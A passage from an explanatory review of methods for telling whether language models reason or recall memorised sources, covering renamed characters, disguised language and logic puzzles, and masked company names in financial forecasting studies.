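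The results with replaced names fit the researchers' explanation poorly. When they used both prompts on renamed scenes, the models did better when told to recall than with no instruction. If the new names had blocked recall, telling the models to recall should not have helped. Jiang and Ferraro also write that the reasoning prompt partly restores performance after the names change, but in their results for the six tasks and three models, it lowered the score in 15 of 18 cases and raised it in two.

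Episodes broadcast after a model's knowledge cutoff would make a better test, because the training data would include the characters but not the lines. If the prompts work as intended, the model should do badly on those episodes with the recall prompt and about as well as on old ones with the reasoning prompt.

### Three readers as a control

Changing names could make a question harder for anyone, so Jiang and Ferraro had three graduate students answer 100 multiple-choice questions about television scenes, first with the original names and then with new ones.

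| Reader | Original names (%) | New names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the series | 46.2 | 47.1 |
| Had not seen the series | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Knew the series | 86.6 | 84.4 |

No reader marked any question as unsolvable. The three readers then looked at each renamed scene alongside its official answer. In 300 judgements, they never found that the new names had changed the answer or made it ambiguous, which is decent evidence that the official answers still hold after renaming.

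The evidence that the questions stay equally hard is weaker. All three readers saw the original version first, so they could have remembered their answers. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The largest change is 2.2 points in the main text and 7.2 in the appendix, but 2.7 when calculated from the scores themselves. One reported score, 46.2%, is impossible on 100 questions marked either right or wrong.

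Knowing the series added at least 26 points to the third reader's score, and almost all of that advantage remained when the names changed. A person who knows *Friends* can presumably tell who is who from what they do. GPT-4o named 78% of the speakers in its series but fell to 32% when the names changed, lower than either of the readers who had never watched the programme. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the readers' questions came from a mixture of tasks, but they suggest that GPT-4o lost more than an unfair advantage over someone reading the scene for the first time.

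### Mysteries with renamed suspects

The effect might be smaller when the model has to follow a plot than in speaker guessing, where the answer is a famous name. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) collected more than 500 out-of-copyright detective novels and stories and asked three OpenAI models who the culprit was. GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and GPT-4o mini 74.1%, across all versions of the stories. In one version all the characters had swapped names, and in others they had the names of Harry Potter characters, Hollywood stars or Bollywood stars.

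Gupta reports a "noticeable drop" in accuracy when the characters swapped names, although people sometimes cite these results as evidence that new names make little difference. Accuracy was higher with the Harry Potter and film-star names, and highest with the original ones. In the abstract, however, widely recognised names reduce accuracy the most. Gupta doesn't state the accuracy for each version in the text, so the size of the drop is hard to judge.

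Even if swapping names had only a small effect on accuracy, that would not show that the models had solved the mysteries. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "A Case of Identity", the culprit is James Windibank, who disguises himself as his stepdaughter's fiancé. Suppose that Windibank and another character exchange names. A model that has memorised only "Windibank did it" will name the wrong person, so the swap does detect that kind of recall. But a model that recognises the plot can recall that the stepfather did it and find his name in the altered text, which gives the right answer without following any of Sherlock Holmes's reasoning.

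Models may not even need to remember the plot, because they read the story before answering and Gupta does not mention removing the ending. Near the end of "A Case of Identity", Holmes locks the door and tells Windibank he has caught him. Anyone who reads that far can identify the culprit, whatever name he is given. To test deduction, the story would have to stop before the reveal, and it would have to be one the model has never seen to rule out memory of the plot.

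Newer models still score lower when characters are renamed, though the drop is much smaller than GPT-4o's in speaker guessing. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models notice hostility behind polite language, tried two sets of replacement names on 508 questions. Four of the five models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, and the fifth kept its accuracy. Reviewers checked that the renamed scenes still made sense, and the researchers dropped 17 questions that depended on a name or could not be repaired. In *STAGE* (2026), which asks 5,010 questions about 151 screenplays, hiding the characters' identities lowered the estimated scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-235B, but none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

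These tests cover what a line means or why a character acts. Recognising the characters helps less with such questions than with naming the speaker, so it is unclear how much of the improvement since GPT-4o comes from better models and how much from the different questions.

### Disguising a language

A model may already know the language in a language puzzle, which is a larger problem than recognising a few names. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 82 problems set for the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in a language, usually an unfamiliar one, with English translations. The solver has to work out the rules and translate something new. GPT-5 can already translate from Welsh, so it may not need to deduce the rules as a contestant who has never heard Welsh would.

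The researchers disguised each language by swapping its letters, under rules that keep the puzzle solvable. The Turkish problem shows why these rules are necessary. The vowel in the Turkish ending for "without" depends on the last vowel before it. The ending is -sız after a or ı, -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, and -süz after ö or ü.

The vowels in each pair belong together because speakers pronounce them with a similar lip shape and tongue position. The disguise may replace e and i with o and u, but it must keep each pair together to preserve the pattern the solver is meant to notice. Experts wrote such rules by hand for every problem. They also removed the language's name and any mention of where people speak it, and created up to six disguised versions of each problem. Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists checked a sample and found that the original steps still solved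 every problem in it.

The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and 0.48 on the disguised ones, where 1 means every answer was exactly right. GPT-5 was the strongest model tested.

Khouja and colleagues also ran a better human control than the one for the television scripts. They gave each of 172 people one problem, randomly assigned in its original or disguised version, so nobody could remember an earlier answer. People did 5.7 points worse on the disguised problems, presumably because the strange spelling distracted them. On the same six problems, the models' average fell by about 8 points, from 0.45 to 0.37, but models trained to reason at length lost 5.8 points, about the same as people.

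So for those six problems, the fall in scores is no evidence that reasoning models were relying on knowledge of the language. But the researchers had picked easy problems so that beginners might be able to solve them, so the result can't be generalised to the rest. In the two hardest groups, the disguise lowered scores more for languages with more speakers. Across the models, scores fell by 0.59 on the Japanese problem and 0.57 on the Italian one. We would expect this pattern if the models had been using Japanese and Italian that they already knew, and unfamiliar spelling alone would not obviously cause it.

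Two further tests help explain how the models got their answers. When Khouja and colleagues removed the examples needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the answers right on the original problems and 2% on the disguised ones. For instance, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples to work from. The researchers also obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online, so no model could have memorised them. Disguising these problems lowered scores by a similar amount.

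The models in *LINGOLY-TOO* therefore did worse mostly because the disguise stopped them from using what they had learned about the languages, whether or not they had seen the problem, rather than because it prevented source recall. A fall in scores after changing the names in a document is ambiguous in the same way. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that every model did worse on documents with fictitious names when the answers changed too, but the models could have been relying on memory of the original document or on knowledge of the people in it.

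### Disguising a logic puzzle

Source recall is easier to isolate in a logic puzzle, because knowledge of the world shouldn't help. In the "Einstein" and "Zebra" puzzles, five neighbours differ in nationality, drink, pet and so on, and the solver uses clues to work out who has what. Both puzzles and their solutions have been widely available online for years.

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, reworded grid puzzles without changing their logic. The clue "The dog owner drinks coffee" states only that two items belong to the same person, so a hobby could replace the drink. In some versions they replaced one to five of the categories, and in others they kept the categories but changed the items, such as yellow to azure. The model had to fill in a grid of 25 cells, and placing the items at random would get about 20% of them right.

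GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the original Einstein grid almost perfectly. They did about as well as chance when all five categories were replaced, and also when the categories stayed the same but the items were new. Changing yellow to azure, for example, should not make the puzzle harder, so the models must have been reproducing the original solution from memory.

The errors of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, are even stronger evidence of recognition. When Beyer and Reed disguised some of the categories, R1 filled in the untouched rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the disguised ones. The clues connect the rows, so a solver deducing the untouched rows would have had to place many of the disguised items too.

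Beyer and Reed generated 4,250 new puzzles as a control instead of testing people. The openly available models did about as well on these as on disguised classics of the same size, so the disguise seems to have made famous puzzles about as hard as ordinary ones.

The models' recall of the Zebra puzzle depended on its familiar set of items rather than its exact wording. Most models did better when Beyer and Reed rephrased the clues than with the wording found online, perhaps because the original uses so many passive sentences. Paraphrasing a well-known text is therefore unlikely to prevent source recall if its distinctive details stay in place.

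### What new names do not hide

Changing names is a good way to test whether a score depends on them. The names in the logic puzzles carry no information, so if changing them makes the score fall to chance, that is close to proof that the model was recalling answers. In a story, the score falls both because the model relied on remembered lines and because it used what the names told it about the characters who speak them.

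The check is much less informative when the score doesn't drop, because a model can recognise a text without its names. Srivastava and colleagues measured this using passages with one named character. They tested the original English, published translations, and new machine translations into six languages, such as Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published version of the books. These are the percentages of passages for which a model named the book and author, averaged over the models:

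| Version of the passage | Name left in | Name masked |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 63.8 | 33.6 |
| Published translation | 47.2 | 13.3 |
| New machine translation | 36.5 | 6.7 |

When the only name was masked, the models still recognised a third of the English passages, most of which were just a few dozen words long. GPT-4o also recognised 69.4% of the new translations when the name was left in, although it could not have read those translations before. Masking the name and translating the passage together reduced average accuracy to 6.7%, but some of that reduction must come from the models being weaker in Yoruba and Tahitian. Accuracy on these tests was close to zero for books published in 2024, which the models had probably not seen, so Srivastava and colleagues can rule out lucky guessing.

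A test-maker can therefore change the names, ask the model to name the source of every item, and report separate scores for the items it recognises and those it doesn't. If the model scores just as high on the items it doesn't recognise, it probably didn't rely on recalling the source. This check is imperfect because a model may remember a plot but not the title.

A model that solves a disguised puzzle has shown that it can work out the answer, but it may still recall the answer when given the original. If it scores 100% on both versions, comparing the scores doesn't show whether it worked out or recalled the answers to the originals. This limit matters more as models improve. The test-maker should report the disguised score as the measure of reasoning.

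In an identification test such as IRC-Bench, the test-maker can't replace the target's name, because that name is the answer. Replacing the other names would remove cues, as when the rewriter turned E. D. Nixon into "a local leader". To check for recognition, the test-maker could instead ask the model which interview a passage comes from, or who the narrator is. IRC-Bench's passages are new summaries of the transcripts, so a model is unlikely to remember their wording, but it might still recognise a former senator's life story and recall whom that senator talked about.

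## Masked texts whose subject can still be recognised

Finance researchers hide company names because they test language models on old news. In a typical test, a model reads a company's news from a past date and predicts whether the share price will rise, and the researcher compares the prediction with what happened. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) points out that a model trained in 2024 has already learned which way shares moved between 2018 and 2020. Economists call the resulting error look-ahead bias.

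Models can remember such data precisely. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on every trading day from 1990 to September 2023. Its answers were off by 0.6% on average, compared with 17% for days after its knowledge cutoff. Telling the model to ignore what it knew did not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. When its standing instructions told it not to use information from after 2010, GPT-4o still judged correctly for 98% of later quarters whether American economic growth had exceeded 2.5%. When the question repeated the instruction, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 quarters.

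Hiding the name is supposed to work better, because a model that doesn't know which company it is reading about shouldn't be able to recall what happened to it. In an early attempt, Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin used a program to find and replace anything in each headline that was spelled like the company's official name. They noted in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) that this was sometimes not enough, since related information can identify a company just as well. For example, a headline that mentions the iPhone still points to Apple after the company's name is removed.

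### Recognition rates from zero to 100%

Later measurements of how often models recognise a masked company differ widely. Mullins, presenting the entity-neutering procedure that Engelberg and colleagues proposed, reported that models do no better than chance at recognising the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked texts with the same approach and found that GPT-4o recognised some companies every time. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models usually pick the right company from a short list. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the trading benchmark KTD-FIN, found that models rarely recognised the company.

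| Study | What the model saw | What it had to do | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins | News articles, masked and paraphrased (over 500,000 in the sample) | Name the company | About chance |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | The chief executive's opening statement from an earnings call, without names, numbers, places or dates | Name the company, quarter and year | Company: 31% for small companies, 100% for Apple, Meta and Microsoft |
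| Dehkordi and colleagues | Up to six news items, without names, dates or share prices | Pick the company from four | 62% to 74% for commercial models |
| Zhu and colleagues | Share prices and trading volumes, without tickers or dates | List five possible tickers and give the date | At most 1.5% for both |

(A ticker is the short code that identifies a share on an exchange. In an earnings call, executives present a company's quarterly results to investors.)

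These results are compatible because the studies differ in how thoroughly they masked the text, how much text they left, how famous the companies were and what they counted as recognition.

### How thorough the masking was

Mullins's low identification rate is partly a result of the procedure, which keeps rewriting a text until a separate model fails to name the company. Several other models also failed, which is still informative.

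Lopez-Lira and colleagues may have used a weaker form of the procedure. They print a masked call from the furniture company Ethan Allen, in which placeholders replace the names, numbers, places and dates, as in "Our time_x sales were up number_a%". The sentences still sound like an executive talking, so it seems a model didn't paraphrase them very thoroughly. GPT-4o correctly identified the company and the date of the call, the first quarter of 2018.

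Heavier rewriting makes recognition harder. In another experiment, Lopez-Lira and colleagues had GPT-4o reduce news headlines to their economic meaning, then masked the results. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico", for example, became a sentence about a firm that could earn more by reaching new consumers in an unnamed place. For companies in the second-largest tenth by market value, GPT-4o identified the company from 3.9% of headlines that were only masked, but from 1.9% of the masked summaries. The rate fell much less for companies in the largest tenth.

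### Long texts about famous companies

GPT-4o recognised large companies far more often than small ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested it on calls from 2006 to 2023, and it named the company in 66% of calls from large companies, 41% from medium-sized ones and 31% from small ones. For each of seven big technology companies, including Amazon and Tesla, the rate was at least 85%. Even 31% is high, because the model had no list of companies to choose from.

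Dating a call was harder, except for Apple, where GPT-4o gave the right quarter and year 93% of the time. For Meta, it gave the right year for 73% of the calls but the right quarter and year for only 2%. Guessing the quarter at random whenever the year was right would have given both correctly for about 18% of the calls, so the model and the database may have labelled quarters differently.

Masked headlines contain far fewer clues to a company's identity. An announcement that an executive has sold shares, for example, looks much the same for any company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore first gave GPT-4o groups of at least ten headlines about one company from the same month. It named the company for 21% of all groups and for 70% of those about the seven technology companies. Given one headline at a time, it named the company for 7.5% of headlines about the largest tenth of companies by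 market value and 0.6% of those about the smallest tenth.

The researchers point out that 7.5% is more than five times the score from random guessing. But always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so GPT-4o may have used little of the information in the headlines. The name cloze test on novels has the same problem, since a model can do well by always naming the main character.

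GPT-4o correctly named the company for 46% of the masked headline summaries about Apple, but for only 3% of those about Google's parent company and 0.6% of those about Nvidia. It is hard to see what in such general sentences would point to Apple, so the model may often guess "Apple" when it can't identify the company. Counting how often it answers "Apple" for summaries about other companies would test this.

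Guessing a favourite answer can't explain the earnings call results, however, because GPT-4o recognised nearly all the calls from several different companies. Masking seems to fail most easily when the text is long and the company is famous. Mullins's result for news articles therefore doesn't guarantee that masking will hide the company in an earnings call.

### Prices without words

KTD-FIN removes the text altogether. A model manages a portfolio of Chinese shares using only prices, trading volumes and statistics calculated from them. Zhu and colleagues masked the data at four levels and recorded the reasons that one model, Step-3.5-Flash, gave for its trades at each level.

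| Level | Ticker | Date | A reason for buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real | Real | Kweichow Moutai is a leading liquor company |
| Stock-blind | Alias, such as asset_0017 | Real | The company's fundamentals remain strong |
| Date-blind | Real | Day number | The rare-earth sector is worth investing in |
| Blinded | Alias | Day number | The 20-day return is high and the volatility low |

The data contain nothing about liquor or rare earths, so the model must have used the ticker to recall these facts. When the ticker was visible, its answer also included a jump in one company's share price on October 18, a date it could not have worked out from the prices. When both ticker and date were hidden, its reasons were based only on the numbers.

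An explanation that contains facts missing from the input does not always show that the model recognised the subject. In the stock-blind case, the model could not see which company it was buying and had no information about fundamentals such as profits or debts. Its reason was apparently a phrase that investors often use. But when an explanation includes a correct and specific fact that is not in the input, this is hard to explain without recognition.

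The aliases stay the same within a run so that the model can follow a share over time, but they change between runs, much like the reshuffled markers that Hermann and colleagues used for news articles. Software also replaces the real tickers and dates in anything the model looks up with a tool, because a single unmasked search result would reveal what the masking hides.

To test the masking, Zhu and colleagues gave ten leading models the blinded data for 200 combinations of share and date. The best model's first guess at the ticker was right 3.0% of the time, and the highest success rate with five guesses was 10.2%. The 1.5% in the earlier table is lower partly because the guess also had to include a date within seven trading days of the true one. Five random guesses among the index's 300 companies would include the right one only 1.7% of the time, so some models evidently used the numbers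 to narrow down the company, perhaps from how volatile the share was. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless regard the remaining leakage as negligible.

Prices reveal much less about a company's identity than text does, even though models have learned some prices. In tests by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o recalled Meta's month-end share price to within 0.4% on average when given the company's name and a date. Naming a company from its prices reverses that question, and Calderon and colleagues found that models answer reverse questions less well. A share's movements over a few weeks also resemble those of many other shares, whereas a single sentence about a new drug may fit only one company.

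### The matched-distractor test

Dehkordi and colleagues used a multiple-choice test instead of asking for a name, because they were testing decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and do not write text. A model could choose the right answer without recognising anything, so it matters how often that would happen.

Dehkordi and colleagues took 400 masked texts about companies in the S&P 500, dated July to September 2025. For each text they listed the true company and three rivals from the same sector and of similar size. Chance would give 25%, but a model can do better without using the text. The true company was always in the news that day, since otherwise there would be no text. Many randomly chosen rivals rarely make the news, so a model that picks the company most often in the news will often be right. They calculated that a guess based only on news activity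 would score 36% against random rivals. They therefore chose rivals with about as much news as the true company, which lowered that score to 28%.

The commercial models scored between 62% and 74%. Laya, an open model, scored 32%, which isn't clearly different from the baseline because the margin of error with 400 texts is about five points either way. The researchers had decided in advance to reject any model that scored above 40%. Every commercial model was over that limit, so they kept three only for comparison.

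Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If a model recognises a share r of the companies and does no better than the baseline on the rest, then

accuracy = r + (1 − r) × 0.28

By this formula, the commercial models recognised between 47% and 64% of the companies and Laya about 6%.

Leftover names can't explain these results, because a separate program checked the masking and found a name, ticker or date in fewer than half a percent of the texts. The models must have used other details. Dehkordi and colleagues deliberately kept figures such as revenue and earnings per share "because they are the news", and they did not paraphrase the articles. They mention a drug approval or a store count as details that could point to one company.

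But a model can also choose correctly by elimination. Drug makers and health insurers belong to the same broad sector, so a text about a drug approval would rule out any insurers on the list. The texts also described how volatile each share was and how strongly it followed the market. These traits can differ between the candidates, and the 28% baseline doesn't account for them. A model that picks the right company from four might therefore be unable to name it without the list. The test would be stricter if the rivals came from the same narrow industry and had similar volatility.

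The method is useful beyond finance. In an identification test such as IRC-Bench, a tester could offer the true target alongside three others of the same type and similar fame. Favouring famous names would then help a model very little.

### Recognising a company without remembering the outcome

A model that recognises a company has not necessarily memorised what its share price did next. For example, it might identify Ethan Allen in early 2018 but not recall whether the shares rose the following day. Look-ahead bias arises only if the model has also memorised the outcome, or something that hints at it, and this influences its prediction.

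*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* describes a direct measure of a model's memory of outcomes. The researcher gives the model only a company's name and a date, and asks whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. The measure adds the probabilities of "up" and "down", so a high total means the model rarely answers "unknown". For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the day of a widely reported surge, the probability of "up" alone was about 99.99%. Because a model can be confident and wrong, the researcher also checks whether its answers match the actual price movements.

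Dehkordi and colleagues did not run such a test, but they offer three findings as evidence that recognition did not drive their results. They asked each model to predict how shares would perform, then calculated the correlation between its ranking of the day's companies and the actual ranking. A correlation of 0 means the predictions were useless, and 1 means they were perfect. For the commercial models, the correlation was about 0.075 for price movements between the previous close and the market's opening, and about zero for movements after the opening. That suggests the models could interpret the news but investors had already acted on it by then.

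Laya hardly recognised any companies but showed the same pattern, so a model can produce the pattern without recognising the companies. However, Laya's correlation before the opening was only half as large as the commercial models', and their advantage could come from better reading or from memory.

The researchers also showed one commercial model the unmasked texts, and its correlation with the whole day's movement rose only from 0.026 to 0.029. If the model had been using remembered outcomes, seeing the names should have helped it more. This is the most direct of the three findings, but it is less convincing for a model that could already recognise many of the companies from the masked texts.

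The commercial models also did worse in the first seven months of 2026 than in late 2025, as did the other models. Having seen the 2026 outcomes in training should have given them an advantage. But models usually learn less about the last months before their cutoff, so relying on memory might produce the same decline. A better argument against memory is that a model with an April 2024 cutoff also declined, though it could not have remembered either period.

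Dehkordi and colleagues concede that none of these findings tests for memorisation. They have registered a test that would, but had not run it as of November 2026. It will use news published after October 21, 2026, when all the models were already out. If the commercial models had been relying on memory, their predictions should worsen more than those of simpler programs without such memory.

A model may also remember an outcome without recognising the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A reader at the time might have found it optimistic, but a model that knows about the 2008 financial crisis may judge it negative, whichever company it concerns. The researchers therefore treat recognition tests as a lower bound. Passing one proves that a model can connect the text to what it remembers, but a model that fails may still be able to do so.

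They support this by reporting that GPT-4o could often identify a company's industry from the masked summaries of headlines. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. With five industries to choose from, GPT-4o was right for 62% of the summaries about consumer companies, but it scored below the 20% expected by chance on three of the other four industries. It probably answered "consumer" too often. The housing example is still persuasive, because it doesn't depend on identifying a company or an industry that the text conceals.

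### When recognition is itself inference

Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the masked Ethan Allen call as containing only generic business language, but it has several useful cues. The speaker mentions "design centers", Ethan Allen's name for its shops, and refers to a wholesale business, a retail division and a division for contract work. The speaker also says that a change in the tax laws had helped earnings, which fits the American tax cuts of December 2017. Most readers couldn't identify the call from any one of these cues, but together they suggest a company and a date. If GPT-4o combined them, it was doing the identification task as intended.

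GPT-4o could instead have remembered the call, which took place years before its knowledge cutoff. The headlines are a better test because some were published after the cutoff. GPT-4o named the company for 21% of the monthly groups of headlines from before the cutoff and 29% of those from after it. The second figure covers only 133 groups, and the mix of companies may have differed, but there is no sign that the model needed to have seen the headlines. It could recognise a company from new reports by using what it had already learned about the company's business.

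On single headlines, GPT-4o's score for the largest companies hardly changed after the cutoff, from 7.5% to 6.9%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the model showed little recall after the cutoff, because 6.9% was no better than a random guess. But the sample had only 14 large companies after the cutoff, compared with 71 before it, so a random guess was much more likely to be right.

Better inference therefore makes masking less effective. A model that is good at combining cues will recognise more companies and can then use whatever it remembers about what happened to them next. Removing more cues would make recognition harder, but the text must still contain enough information for a prediction. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give an example. The sentence "A company reported weak demand" doesn't reveal which company it is about, but it is of little use for prediction. A report that a smartphone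 maker had weak demand in China in late 2018 is more useful, but it clearly refers to Apple.

The matched-distractor test has not yet separated inference from source recall, because the commercial models came out a year after the news in the 400 texts and may have seen the original articles. Dehkordi and colleagues plan to repeat the test with masked news published after the models' release. If the models recognise companies as often in the newer texts, they can do so from general knowledge of each business. A clear drop would suggest they partly relied on remembering the events in the original test.

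## What a change in score after masking shows

A fall in score after masking measures memorisation only if hiding the names affects nothing except the model's access to memory. Researchers often make this assumption. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the names and 55% without them, for example, they may attribute the 25-point fall to answers the model had remembered.

Masking may also remove information that a careful reader would need, as it did with the CNN questions that became unanswerable even for people. A model may handle a sentence full of numbered placeholders badly because the text is awkward, even if nothing important is missing. Sometimes the name was misleading the model, and removing it raises the score. These effects can occur together, and a single before-and-after comparison shows only their sum.

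### Earnings calls from after the cutoff

Wu and colleagues studied masking with 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, all later than GPT-4o-mini's knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The model read each transcript and estimated how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade the company's credit within twelve months. It could not have learned the outcomes in training, so if masking removed only remembered outcomes, the model should have predicted downgrades as well from the masked transcripts as from the originals.

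The researchers masked every transcript in two ways. In one version, software replaced names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders. In the other, a language model used entity neutering, which also paraphrases the text if the company is still recognisable. The last column below shows how many percentage points the actual downgrade rate rose when the model's estimate was one standard deviation higher, allowing for the company's finances and industry, with zero meaning that the estimate didn't help predict downgrades.

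| Version of the transcript | Companies GPT-4o-mini could still name (%) | Rise in downgrade rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not tested | 6.1 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 | 4.7 |
| Entity neutering | 9.0 | 4.9 |

Both masked versions still predicted downgrades, but less well than the originals. When Wu and colleagues put the original and masked estimates into the same regression, the masked one added nothing detectable.

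The two versions lost about the same amount, although GPT-4o-mini could name the company in two-thirds of one and less than a tenth of the other. If the loss came from no longer recognising the company, the placeholder version should have lost much less. (The model named companies when asked to, however, and may not have tried to identify them while estimating credit risk.)

Wu and colleagues illustrate the loss with a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is a sign of deeper trouble at a retailer close to bankruptcy, but it may be a sign of disciplined cost control at a highly profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and the model has to treat them alike.

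They describe the effect with a simple equation:

A = ρR + u

R is the estimate from the original transcript and A is the estimate from the masked transcript, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ, was about 0.90. For each document, u is the difference between A and the value the equation predicts from R. For example, if a company's original estimate is 2, the equation predicts a masked estimate of 1.8. If the masked estimate is 1, u is −0.8. In the layoff example, u would be positive for the technology company, which now looks riskier than it should, and negative for the retailer.

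If u contains no useful information, the masked estimate should predict downgrades 0.90 times as strongly as the original. That would be 5.5 points, a little more than the observed 4.7 and 4.9 but well within the margin of error.

The researchers also propose measuring how far the two estimates disagree on each document, after allowing for ρ. Where this gap was one standard deviation larger, the link between the masked estimate and actual downgrades was 37% weaker for placeholders and 24% weaker for entity neutering. Anyone can calculate the gap without knowing the outcomes, but on older documents a large gap could also mean that masking had blocked a remembered outcome.

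### Which details the model needed

To find out which details mattered, Wu and colleagues restored one type at a time in the placeholder version.

| Details left in the transcript | Rise in downgrade rate (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 |
| Places | 4.9 |
| Products, events, laws and similar | 5.1 |
| People and organisations | 5.8 |
| Numbers and dates | 5.8 |
| All | 6.1 |

Restoring either the numbers or the names of people and organisations recovered about four-fifths of the loss. The two seem partly interchangeable, perhaps because identifying a company helps a model less when it already has the company's figures. But numbers and names are the most common types of detail in the transcripts, so restoring them puts back more text.

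The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rate ten factors that S&P considers, such as liquidity and competitive position, and support each rating with an exact quotation. Masking reduced the number of supported ratings by less than 4%, but it often changed the quotation. For competitive position, only about a third of the quotations stayed the same. When the model rated a factor in both versions, it tended to judge the risk higher after masking.

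To divide the loss between these two changes, Wu and colleagues calculated two intermediate scores. One used the evidence from the masked transcript but kept the original ratings of any passage cited in both versions. The other kept the original evidence but used the new ratings of those shared passages. Averaged over both orders of making the changes, about 41% of the loss came from evidence that disappeared or was replaced, and about 59% from passages that the model rated differently.

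The 59% doesn't mean the model misread identical sentences, because the researchers ignored names and numbers when matching quotations. "Sales fell 12%" and "sales fell NUMBER_1" could count as the same passage, so some of what they call a different reading comes from information that masking removed. The model also supplied the quotations as its evidence, and they may not be what determined its ratings.

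The original text also gave better results than the masked text with GPT-4o and o3-mini, and when the task was to predict share prices, investment or sales growth. But for share prices after earnings calls, masking weakened the relationship by only about 6%.

Engelberg and colleagues, who proposed entity neutering, treat the difference between original and masked results as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. Masking also removes information, which only adds to the difference. If that were the only problem, the limit would still hold, though it could be far too high. But the difference is not an upper limit if the name was making the model's predictions worse.

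### When the name gets in the way

Glasserman and Lin had found signs of this in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. In 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. Their simulated strategy bought shares after good news, bet against them after bad news, and held each position for about a day. They then repeated the test, replacing the company's name and main products with "Blahblahblah". The table gives average daily returns in hundredths of a percent, before trading costs.

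| Headlines | Original | Company hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, within the training period | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Thomson Reuters, within the training period | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Collected from the web, after the training period | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the training period | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Returns improved after masking in three of the four comparisons, although only the Thomson Reuters result from the training period was clearly significant. Glasserman and Lin had expected masking to reduce returns in that period, because a model that remembers what a share did next should profit from seeing the name. They explain the result by a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's reading of the news. The effect seemed stronger for large companies, which GPT-3.5 presumably knew more about.

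A rise in score after masking doesn't rule out memorisation. For example, one headline announced that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. With Allergan's name visible, GPT-3.5 rated the news bad for Allergan's shares, citing debt and the difficulty of merging. With the name hidden, it rated the news good, and the shares did rise 6%. The deal collapsed six months later, so memorised information about the collapse may have influenced the first answer. If so, memorisation made the prediction for the next day worse.

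Whether masking helps can also depend on the measure. For web headlines from the training period, Glasserman and Lin found that hiding the company's identity increased wrong calls from 18% to 39%, and their figures imply that correct calls fell from 19% to 16%. Yet trading returns improved. Glasserman and Lin point out that the model's errors were costlier when the name was visible. The average loss was 2.4% when the original headline led to a wrong call and the masked one to a neutral answer, and 1.0% in the reverse case. But the first case accounted for 1.7% of observations and the second for 20.5%, so the difference in average loss can't explain the improved returns for these headlines.

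Wu and colleagues found that original headlines did slightly better than masked ones, but they replaced every name and number, 38% of the text on average, while Glasserman and Lin left the numbers and other companies' names in place. Wu and colleagues also used a newer model. The two results are compatible, because hiding only the company's name removes a possible distraction while losing little information.

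*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) measures a name's influence more directly. A model rates the same financial sentence from 1 to 5 with and without the company's name in the prompt, and the paper defines the difference as bias. But a difference shows only that the name changed the rating, and in the layoff example the name should change it.

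An unchanged score can be misleading too. When Zhu and colleagues hid tickers and dates from a trading model that could look up market data, its median return changed only from −2.1% to −1.8%, even though its stated reasons for trading had changed. Without market data, the model traded on the tickers alone and returned −0.2%, but when they were hidden it stayed in cash and returned zero. Memory was clearly affecting the model's decisions, but both sets of decisions earned so little that the returns barely differed.

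### The same masking on unseen material

The best control for memory is to apply the same masking to material that the model can't have seen. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) was an early study to use knowledge cutoffs to sort test problems into ones GPT-4 had probably seen and ones it probably had not. Masking both groups adds a second comparison, and the method is then called difference-in-differences. The example below uses invented numbers and includes a neutral edit, which changes about as much text as masking does but hides nothing the model needs.

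| Invented scores (%) | Original | Neutral edit | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from before the cutoff | 80 | 76 | 55 |
| Texts from after the cutoff | 62 | 58 | 50 |

Hiding names lowers the score by 25 points on the old texts and 12 on the new ones. The model can't remember the new texts, so those 12 points must have other causes. If those causes have the same effect on the old texts, they account for about 12 of the 25 points, and the other 13 are the estimated effect of remembering the texts. The neutral edit lowers the score by 4 points in both groups, which leaves 8 of the 12 points to be explained by lost information and by general knowledge that the model can no longer connect to the names.

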